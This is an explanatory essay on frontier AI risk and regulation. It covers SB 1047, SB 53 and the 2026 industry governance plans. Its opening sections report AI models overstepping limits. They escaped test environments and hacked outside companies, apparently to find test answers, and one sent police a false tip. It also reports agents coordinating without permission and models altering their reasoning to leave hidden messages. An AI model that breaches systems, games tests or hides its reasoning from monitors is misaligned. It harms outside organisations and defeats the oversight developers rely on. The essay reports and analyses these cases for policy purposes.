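In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran them with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed it had cut off from the internet. The models got out without human direction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, METR investigated and concluded that more than 700 AI agents (copies of a model working through tasks on their own) took part in the attack.

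The damage was small. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and it found no tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It had not finished checking whether the intruder had seen customers' data. OpenAI nonetheless called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). It also slowed the scaling of its models, partly because an upcoming model might reach the level of hacking ability that its own framework calls critical (MLex, *OpenAI to slow launch of new AI models after Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

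Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that in six of them, Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. In the worst case, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful code a model had released ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

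The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that ran the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. A week later, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular made the same error. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also relayed a report that the model had altered the victim's internal systems. Irregular replied that the model had not escaped its test environment or done anything sophisticated.

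More cases followed in the autumn. OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). In October, Anthropic reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. Anthropic said this batch of incidents had minimal real-world impact, but the police called the company's two-month delay in finding and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

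### How the four claims stand up

These cases show that AI models can harm outsiders by doing things their developers did not intend. But no incident in 2026 came near the casualties or damage that the state laws use to define a catastrophe, so Huang's statement that the worst scenarios have not materialised is still true. In a letter about Meta's incident in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued that the country "cannot wait for a more consequential incident" before it sets federal standards for testing and containment.

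The probability of a catastrophe is as hard to measure as it was in 2023. Anthropic's review found about one intrusion in every 23,500 test runs, but these were small incidents under one faulty set-up, and there is no known way to turn that rate into the chance of a large one. Informed people still rely on personal judgement, and they disagree enormously. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*, while Huang puts the chance by 2030 at zero.

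The claim that no believable mechanism exists has failed for cyberattacks. Models can find serious flaws in important software, and they can break into companies that nobody told them to attack. Some experts think OpenAI wrongly blamed its technology for one such attack. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026) that switching off safeguards "is a human decision". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told the same outlet that this was the most autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a cyber operation. These views are compatible, because the attack took both a human mistake and a capable model. The need for a human mistake isn't very reassuring, since people make mistakes all the time.

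The argument that the risk is too vague to regulate is now much weaker for cyberattacks, because the incidents point to specific precautions. A regulator could require developers to check that test environments are sealed, monitor tests as they run and notify victims quickly.

But the same incidents also support Amodei's worry about writing laws too early. The Hugging Face attack would apparently fit none of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole a model's weights, and the clause on deception excludes behaviour during a test. The drafters had foreseen loss of control, but not that it would happen during a safety test.

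### Biological weapons and loss of control

None of the 2026 incidents involved biology. A model looking for software flaws can check its work on a computer within seconds, whereas making a pathogen takes laboratory work that Ng says no chatbot can do for anyone. What happened at Hugging Face doesn't answer that objection. The cyber results do weaken the more general belief that models only repeat what they have read and can't match experts at hard technical work. This makes it more plausible that models could give expert help with biology, but doesn't show that they can.

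If the biological risk is real, it may also be harder to defend against than the risk of cyberattacks. Amodei argues that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and that a biological catastrophe could be much more severe. Companies can patch a program within days of finding a flaw, although Anthropic's figures show that they often don't. Developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes far longer.

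The evidence on loss of control is more suggestive. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. A year later, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack partly to agents that communicated without permission, kept working on tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI had lost control of these agents in the everyday sense of the words.

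OpenAI regained control, though, and Hugging Face had caught and contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A catastrophic loss of control would require models that keep going while capable people are trying hard to stop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicted in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

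The prediction assumes that models will become more capable without becoming better behaved. Anthropic's July report offers a little evidence against that. Of the three Claude models involved, the oldest kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic drew "cautious optimism" from this but warned that three isolated cases prove very little. There is also some evidence for the assumption. According to Financial Express' *Scaring people is unnecessary*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, pointed to OpenAI's discovery that models had altered their own written reasoning to leave messages for later versions. Developers read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, so tampering with it would make misbehaviour harder to catch.

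### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators have faced this problem with other technologies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

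A rule passed in 2023 would have affected a handful of labs and fairly few users, but legislators could hardly have guessed that one of the first serious incidents would involve hundreds of agents cheating on a security test. Studying the misbehaviour of the models of the time would not have helped much either. Amodei compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 legislators could read detailed accounts of what goes wrong, but AI was already writing most of the code at the major AI companies, and anyone who wanted to keep a copy of a published open-weight model already had one.

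The dilemma is harder with AI because there may be little time to act between understanding the technology's risks and coming to depend on it. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks that in that time models could go from amusing toys to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter."

Because early and late rules both have drawbacks, the dilemma isn't an argument for regulating early. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which counts against both releasing a model that nobody can withdraw and passing a detailed statute that legislators won't get around to amending. Transparency laws do fairly well by this standard, because they cost little and produce the information needed to write a better law.

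### When waiting pays

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safety rule that costs the industry $200 million a year is then worth having if it averts more than 20% of the risk. The table shows the rule's expected benefit minus its cost over five years, without discounting. All the numbers here and in the table are invented.

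| Invented case | Start the rule now | Wait a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows what to test for. A rule written now averts 10% of the risk and stays on the books unchanged. A rule written in a year averts 40%. | –$500 million | +$800 million | Wait |
| Regulators know what to test for. The rule averts 40% of the risk whenever it starts. | +$1,000 million | +$800 million | Act now |
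| Regulators know what to test for, but dangerous models spread during the year. A rule that starts now averts 40% of the risk, and a late one only 15%. | +$1,000 million | –$200 million | Act now |

When nobody knows what to test for, the early rule averts $100 million of expected loss a year but costs $200 million, a net loss of $100 million a year. Waiting one year avoids the first year's loss and allows four years of a good rule instead. If the legislature could be trusted to replace the bad rule after a year, starting now would produce a total net benefit of $700 million, only slightly less than waiting would.

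Waiting is also useful only if somebody learns from it. If companies keep their test results private, a legislature may know no more after a year than it did before. A reporting duty that cost $10 million and produced the missing knowledge would be well worth the money here, and Anthropic made roughly this case for transparency laws.

The probability of catastrophe matters as much as the timing. A rule that averts 40% of the risk breaks even when the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. Somebody who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose the rule, because it would avert $40 million of expected loss at a cost of $200 million, while somebody who puts it at 1% should support it. Nobody can yet test which estimate is right.

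The calculation stops being useful when the possible loss is much larger. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the break-even chance falls to 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000. Nobody can tell whether the real chance is above or below that, and a big enough imagined disaster would justify almost any rule. Andreessen's complaint about untestable predictions is strongest here, and it is a good reason not to base a law on extinction alone when smaller and better understood harms would support the law.

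Regulators now seem to have the clearest idea of what to test for in cyber risk. They seem to have less idea for loss of control, at least beyond simple precautions such as sealing and monitoring test environments. Biological risk is harder to classify, because waiting to regulate is safe only if small accidents come before large ones. The industry learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack, which did very little damage, but a first biological attack might do much more.

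### Who still calls the risks exaggerated

Huang was the most prominent critic of the warnings in late 2026. He said in September that there was a "0 per cent chance" of AI ending the world by 2030 and that such predictions were not grounded in science, as Eastern Eye's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance AI* reported. He has no more data for his prediction of zero than Hubinger has for 10%. Huang suggested the same month that talk of cyber risk was a way to sell security products, although Nvidia had been a launch partner in Anthropic's programme to repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, said in Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that Huang would be more credible if he addressed the fears one by one.

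In August Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for a different priority in an essay warning against the concentration of advanced AI in a few companies, institutions or governments (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Concentration is a real danger, but it does not reduce the other risks, and the essay came out within a week of Meta's disclosure that its model had hacked another company. LeCun, Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still doubt today's models show that uncontrollable superintelligence is close, but someone can share that doubt and still worry about cyberattacks.

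Huang and Zuckerberg have accepted part of the case for precautions. On 29 September they joined the heads of other AI companies in signing a voluntary White House accord, which calls for developers to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and to make sure the models don't hack into other systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Their remaining objections are mostly to the more extreme forecasts and to new laws.

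Their best argument is that the incidents of 2026 were ordinary failures that better engineering can keep from happening again. Companies switched off safeguards or left a connection open, and the damage was slight. Huang adds that product liability and cybersecurity laws already apply to AI companies, and that some of those calling for a slowdown really want relief from existing law. He has a point about one part of Amodei's plan, since Amodei says that some forms of coordination between competing labs are legally difficult and would need government support.

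Existing law covers some of this. Hugging Face could presumably sue OpenAI for negligence. But laws against hacking mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent at OpenAI. The false murder tip raises the same difficulty. In Pennsylvania it is a misdemeanour to knowingly give the police false information, but as Geo News pointed out, the statute specifies "a person". Claude is not a person, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip until more than two months after Claude sent it.

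## Duties before release: the dispute over California's SB 1047

Most existing law that applies to AI companies takes effect after somebody has been hurt. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions before training and before release, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The dispute left an unusually good record of what companies think of such duties, because they responded to a specific bill in signed letters, and anyone can check their claims against its text.

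### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Its April draft applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and to any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024.

In the original wording, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability. This meant an ability that made it much easier to cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to do at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through crimes that a model committed on its own. The list ended with other threats of similar severity. A developer that could not rule all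 this out had to:

- protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down promptly;
- write a safety and security protocol, including tests, that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harm;
- hold back from training or releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
- certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

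Developers would send the certificates and reports to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for a later violation. A court could also order the developer to delete the model. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

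Legislators rewrote much of the bill before passing it at the end of August. The California Legislature's final text covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty to take reasonable care and added a yearly outside audit from 2026. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that the August amendments also removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division.

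The developer judged whether the remaining risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could challenge that judgement in court. No version of the bill required the state to approve a model.

On 8 May, a coalition of trade groups opposed the bill in a letter published by the software association SIIA (2024) because it would "require" a positive safety determination before training. The amendments of 16 April had already made that determination optional. Developers of less capable models could use it to exempt themselves from the bill's other duties.

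### Testing without agreed tests

Meta objected in June that the bill would hold companies to standards that did not exist. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that there were no benchmarks for the kind of safety testing Wiener had in mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that auditors would face the same problem as developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature.

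Meta had a good case against the spring drafts. Testers can show that a model is able to help with a weapon, but if they fail to get such help, someone more skilled may still succeed. The April draft nonetheless required tests good enough to rule out a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out. It also required developers to follow all relevant guidance from the Frontier Model Division, which did not exist yet.

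The objection was much weaker by the end of August. Under the final text, developers chose their own tests and only had to "consider" official guidance. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply from the bill's supporters to critics in Congress, pointed out that NIST, the federal standards agency, had published detailed guidance in July. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a coalition of business groups cited the same guidance as a sign that the federal government was dealing with the problem. Guidance good enough to make a state law unnecessary would presumably also have helped companies comply with one.

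In a letter of 23 July to the chair of an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. This is a strong argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty to test carefully, because what a careful company does will change as the tests improve.

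### Reasonable care before anything has gone wrong

Reasonable care is the usual standard in negligence cases, where a court asks what a sensible person would have done in the defendant's place. The companies complained that SB 1047 applied this standard to disasters that had never happened. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce asked whether it could ever be reasonable to go ahead with a model if the developer could not totally eliminate the chance of misuse.

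The final text of SB 1047 allowed a developer to release a model that carried some risk, because the bill prohibited only unreasonable risks. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other companies' protocols, and how thoroughly the developer had investigated the risks. Drivers also have a duty to take reasonable care before any accident happens, and that duty doesn't prevent them from driving.

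A century of court cases has established what counts as careful driving, but developers in 2024 had no comparable guidance on how hard to look for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) called the standards "exceedingly ambiguous", which was exaggerated but partly true. The final bill also kept an open-ended category of "other grave harms" that gave developers little idea of what else to test for.

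The business coalition was less fair when it warned that the definition of critical harm covered automated phishing campaigns. The coalition did not mention that such a campaign would count only if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

The best-known claim about SB 1047, that developers could be jailed for an honest failure to foresee misuse, was wrong. Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, circulated a letter in which more than 130 founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported. The claim was based on the bill's perjury clause, but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* explained that perjury in California means wilfully stating something that one knows to be false.

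Andreessen Horowitz made the more careful argument that executives would have to sign sworn certificates containing guesses about future risks, and that their lawyers would add every danger they could think of. This was a reasonable criticism of the July draft. In August the legislature replaced the sworn certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance.

### Answering for what other people do

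The coalition also compared developers to engine makers whom the state would hold "automatically liable" for any dangerous car that somebody built around their engine. Under the bill, a developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of its duties and its model had caused the harm or "materially enabled" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

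The coalition had a stronger argument in its example of a stranger who retrains a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. The bill required developers to consider what modified copies of their models might do. Someone who retrained a model would become its developer and take over the duties only if they used more than 3×10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

This part of the final text was carelessly drafted. Read literally, it extended the original developer's duties to a retrained copy only if the retraining had cost more than $10 million. That would exclude the cheap modifications the coalition had in mind, which the drafters presumably meant to include.

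Whether such a duty is fair depends on what a developer can do about misuse. Anthropic argued that courts would rightly not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its laptop, because the maker could not realistically prevent it. A developer, however, can in principle train a model to refuse. This answers the engine analogy well when the developer runs the model on its own servers, but less well for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away.

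Open-weight developers had a particular reason to worry about the shutdown requirement. Andreessen Horowitz read the July draft as requiring them to be able to switch off models they no longer controlled, which would be impossible. The final text required a shutdown capability only for models under the developer's control. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a "kill switch". This seems to add little to the existing danger, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so can an intruder who gains control of those servers.

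### States, national security and companies leaving

OpenAI hardly discussed these details. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security and that the federal government has the expertise to handle them. It said states would compete with the federal government for scarce specialists, leaving both worse off. It supported a federal framework and thought states should concentrate on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

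The description of the bill was accurate. California's attorney general would have enforced rules about weapons of mass destruction, with help from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. But a board that small would not have drained the federal government of experts. The bill also left testing to developers, who would have had to consider guidance from federal bodies, and it would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

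The stronger part of OpenAI's argument was that one national rule is better than many state ones. Anthropic agreed in principle but, in a letter to Newsom also dated 21 August, doubted that Congress would act in time (Anthropic, 2024). Former OpenAI employees William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*. OpenAI had called for licences for powerful models only a year before, a stricter duty than any in SB 1047.

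OpenAI also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Google wrote that the bill would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and NVCA warned that even a small exodus of start-ups could hurt the state's tax revenue. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" and said the rules would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was based. He added that people had made the same prediction about California's 2018 privacy law, and it had not come true.

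The bill did not contain what Wiener described. Its definition of a developer mentioned neither an office in California nor customers there. Andreessen Horowitz noticed this and argued that courts presume state laws apply only within the state, so a company could avoid the bill's requirements by moving its development elsewhere. The courts might have disagreed, but one sentence in the bill could have settled whether it covered development outside California.

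The firm's evidence that companies would leave was mixed. Its examples of companies turning away from California included Apple, which had announced a campus in North Carolina but kept its headquarters in California. It also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI features from the EU. This shows that companies will keep a product out of a strict market, although Apple was responding to the EU's competition rules for large platforms rather than to AI safety rules. Because the bill never took effect, we don't know which companies would have left.

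### Punishing a failure to prepare and punishing harm

Anthropic's main objection was to what it called "pre-harm enforcement", in which the state can fine a developer for poor precautions before any disaster has happened, just as police can fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody. The alternative is to wait for a disaster and then make the developer pay for its part in it, as a driver can be sued after a crash.

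In July Anthropic proposed relying mostly on the second method. Every company whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a protocol, but the state would not decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that companies had a protocol, followed it and told the truth about it. If a defect in the protocol then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had misused the model.

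The advantage is that the state doesn't need to know which precautions work. Developers know their models better than any agency does, and the prospect of paying for a disaster gives them a reason to use that knowledge. Anthropic thought the approach should also appeal to people who doubt the risks, because they could choose not to guard against them "at their own peril", though most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

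A more basic difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer worth $20 billion can spend $150 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution averts an expected loss of $500 million, so society should want it. But the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so the precaution saves it only 0.5% of that, or $100 million. A developer that cared only about money would therefore not buy the precaution unless it were worth more, for example $100 billion.

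Liability has other gaps. Victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and the executives who skimped on testing may have left before a court rules. In August, Anthropic mentioned insurance regulation as one possibility. Such regulation could help with the first company's problem if it made developers buy insurance and insurers could price the risk.

Rules that apply before any harm avoid these problems but create others. If the state requires the wrong precaution, the developer spends $150 million without making anyone safer. The rules also delay harmless models, and the people who would have benefited from them sooner are unlikely to complain, because they won't know what they missed. The case for acting beforehand is therefore strongest where the harm would be too large for the company to pay for and the state has a fair idea of what to require. Most of the companies' letters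 focused on whether the state knew what to require, with little discussion of whether a company could pay for the harm.

SB 1047 ended up mixing the two methods. The April draft allowed fines without harm, but let courts issue injunctions only over harm or an imminent threat. The final text reversed this by requiring harm or an imminent threat for the main fines, while letting the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation. An injunction costs a company less than a large fine if it only orders the company to finish its tests, but more if it delays a major launch.

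### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill if legislators accepted all its amendments, and that it might if they accepted only some. Wiener said the August changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the bill's final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
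|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only the duty to publish and follow a protocol, honesty about it, and action against imminent catastrophic risks | Partly: the main fines require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions do not |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but other state bodies receive some of its powers |
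| Remove the threat of perjury | Yes |
| Remove rules on the pricing of models and computing power | Yes |
| Publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly: developers publish it, but the attorney general can demand the full version |
| Treat a retrained model as new only if retraining costs $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, plus a compute threshold |
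| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly: the text no longer mentions deletion, but courts can order any appropriate remedy |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |
| Remove the customer checks by computing clusters | No |
| Narrow the protection for whistleblowers and exclude contractors | No |
| Remove the open-ended category of harm | No |

Anthropic told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It said the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. It liked the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, the clearer liability for foreseeable misuse, and the incentive to improve the science of testing. It still disliked the injunctions, and it worried that state rules for auditors could indirectly impose detailed requirements.

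This was short of an endorsement, but it undermined the claim that the bill would be ruinous for large developers, because Anthropic would have had to comply and expected the burden to be manageable. However, Anthropic had less to lose than some competitors because it already had a safety policy of the kind the bill required. Requiring everyone to write one would have added little to Anthropic's burden and removed an advantage from any rival without one.

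The letter is also relevant to Amodei's later explanation of why Anthropic waited before asking for binding rules. He told Newsom that serious misuse might become possible in one to three years, and that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three. Mythos Preview appeared about 20 months later, and Amodei called for mandatory testing two months after that. Anthropic took a weaker position in 2024 than the one it had put to the Senate in 2023, but it said in advance when it expected to change that position.

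### Support from people who worked on the models

Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill. He was suing OpenAI at the time, but the bill would also have applied to large models from xAI. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

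The supporters' best argument was that the leading companies had already promised to do most of what the bill required. The companies had made voluntary commitments on testing to the White House and at international summits. Wiener wanted to make such promises binding because, he said, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what pressure they would be under to make a profit. An opponent could reply that a company may sensibly promise to try something without wanting a court to enforce it. This is a fair objection to a law that specifies detailed tests, but not to a basic requirement to test.

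Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety procedures required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

The bill probably would not have prevented the episode. By Andreessen Horowitz's count, no model had passed 3×10^25 FLOP by the spring of 2023, so a model from 2022 would have fallen well below the final bill's threshold. The whistleblower clause also protected employees who reported smaller models, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The episode is better evidence that internal rules can fail under commercial pressure than that this bill would have fixed the problem.

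### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected to choosing which models to regulate by the cost and scale of their training instead of their actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also worried that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

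He was right about the bill's text. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum training cost was written into the bill itself, so a dangerous model that cost $5 million to train would not have been covered. The business coalition had made the same criticism. But the obvious remedy was to cover more models, which the companies asking for a veto did not want.

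Newsom's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that the threshold was his main objection. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. His veto message reads more like a refusal to impose strict duties while methods for dealing with catastrophic risk were, in his words, "rapidly evolving". In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

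### What California kept

Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on an alternative to SB 1047, and Senator Scott Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. *What They Are Saying*, from Wiener's office, lists the new bill's provisions: published safety protocols, reports of the most critical incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. All four were in SB 1047 in some form, and the big companies had said little against the whistleblower clause even in 2024.

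SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the customer checks by operators of computing clusters. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the highest fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, though the state no longer has to show harm or an imminent threat before seeking a fine. Most incident reports are due within 15 days, as Anthropic had requested, whereas New York and Illinois later chose the 72 hours in SB 1047.

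SB 53 resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024 but lacks an important part of it, a clause making a developer share liability if a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe. Anthropic had told Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It had thought it important to add "harder incentives".

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, and praised it for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That description fits the April draft of SB 1047 much better than the version Newsom vetoed. In August 2024, Anthropic had called the bill's required protocols flexible and said each company could decide their details.

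## Who decides whether a model is released?

Neither SB 1047 nor the state laws that followed it required developers to get outside approval before releasing a model. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for such a requirement in 2023. By 2025 OpenAI's chief executive was speaking against it, and in 2026 the largest developers published rival plans for who should make the final decision on a release.

### Licences, 2023 to 2025

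In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to take away the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman wanted those standards to include tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. He also wanted independent experts to audit whether companies met the standards.

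Microsoft published a broader plan the same month. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft proposed a regulator that would license both the release of powerful models and the data centres used for training. By licensing data centres, the government could have stopped a model before it was trained. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure would have "safety brakes" to disconnect an AI system that misbehaved.

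The politics had changed by 2025. President Trump had scrapped a Biden-era requirement for companies to share safety test results with the government. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation might kill the industry and suggested that AI companies asking for rules might only want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. At a Senate hearing in May, Ted Cruz asked Altman how badly a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval would hurt America in its race with China. Altman said it would be "disastrous". This was close to a reversal of his earlier support for licensing, which is a form of prior approval, though he had never asked for a heavy-handed system.

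### The plans of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) called its plan the Advanced AI Framework. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Google proposed an industry-funded body called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, took that idea further in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's answer in August in *The Future is for Everyone*.

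| Plan | Which models | Who tests | Who decides on release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Above 10^25 FLOP, if the developer also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer, unless an agency or a court steps in | Fines that rise with global revenue; bans on further releases |
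| OpenAI | "The most capable" models, with no figure | CAISI, and assessors that CAISI certifies | The developer, after hearing CAISI's advice | "Enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, with no amounts |
| Google | Above 10^26 FLOP for now; later, a test of capability | The developer; later, outside auditors too | The developer, after attesting to FARO that it followed its own framework | FARO enforces its rules; no sanctions specified |
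| Hassabis | Models that reach certain scores on a standards body's benchmarks | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The developer at first, later the standards body | Later, exclusion from the US market |
| Meta | New advanced models from leading labs | The developer, and the government using partly trained copies | The developer | None |

Anthropic's compute threshold is the same as the EU's and lower than the one in the state laws. Its spending test would also cover a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything. The state laws exempt such a laboratory from their heavier duties.

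Amodei's comparison with aeroplanes extends to their regulator. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block releases "from Day 1", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. His essay is that firm, but the framework is more tentative. Anthropic lists government review under "possible approaches" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter system. In the version it describes, an agency could act in four situations:

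- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator did not get enough time or access;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

OpenAI would make CAISI's evaluation compulsory once CAISI has the necessary staff and equipment. CAISI would test the model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but OpenAI rules out any power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards for AI. That is hard to reconcile with letting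 a private company make the most important decision about each model, unless publicity and the courts can discipline the company well enough.

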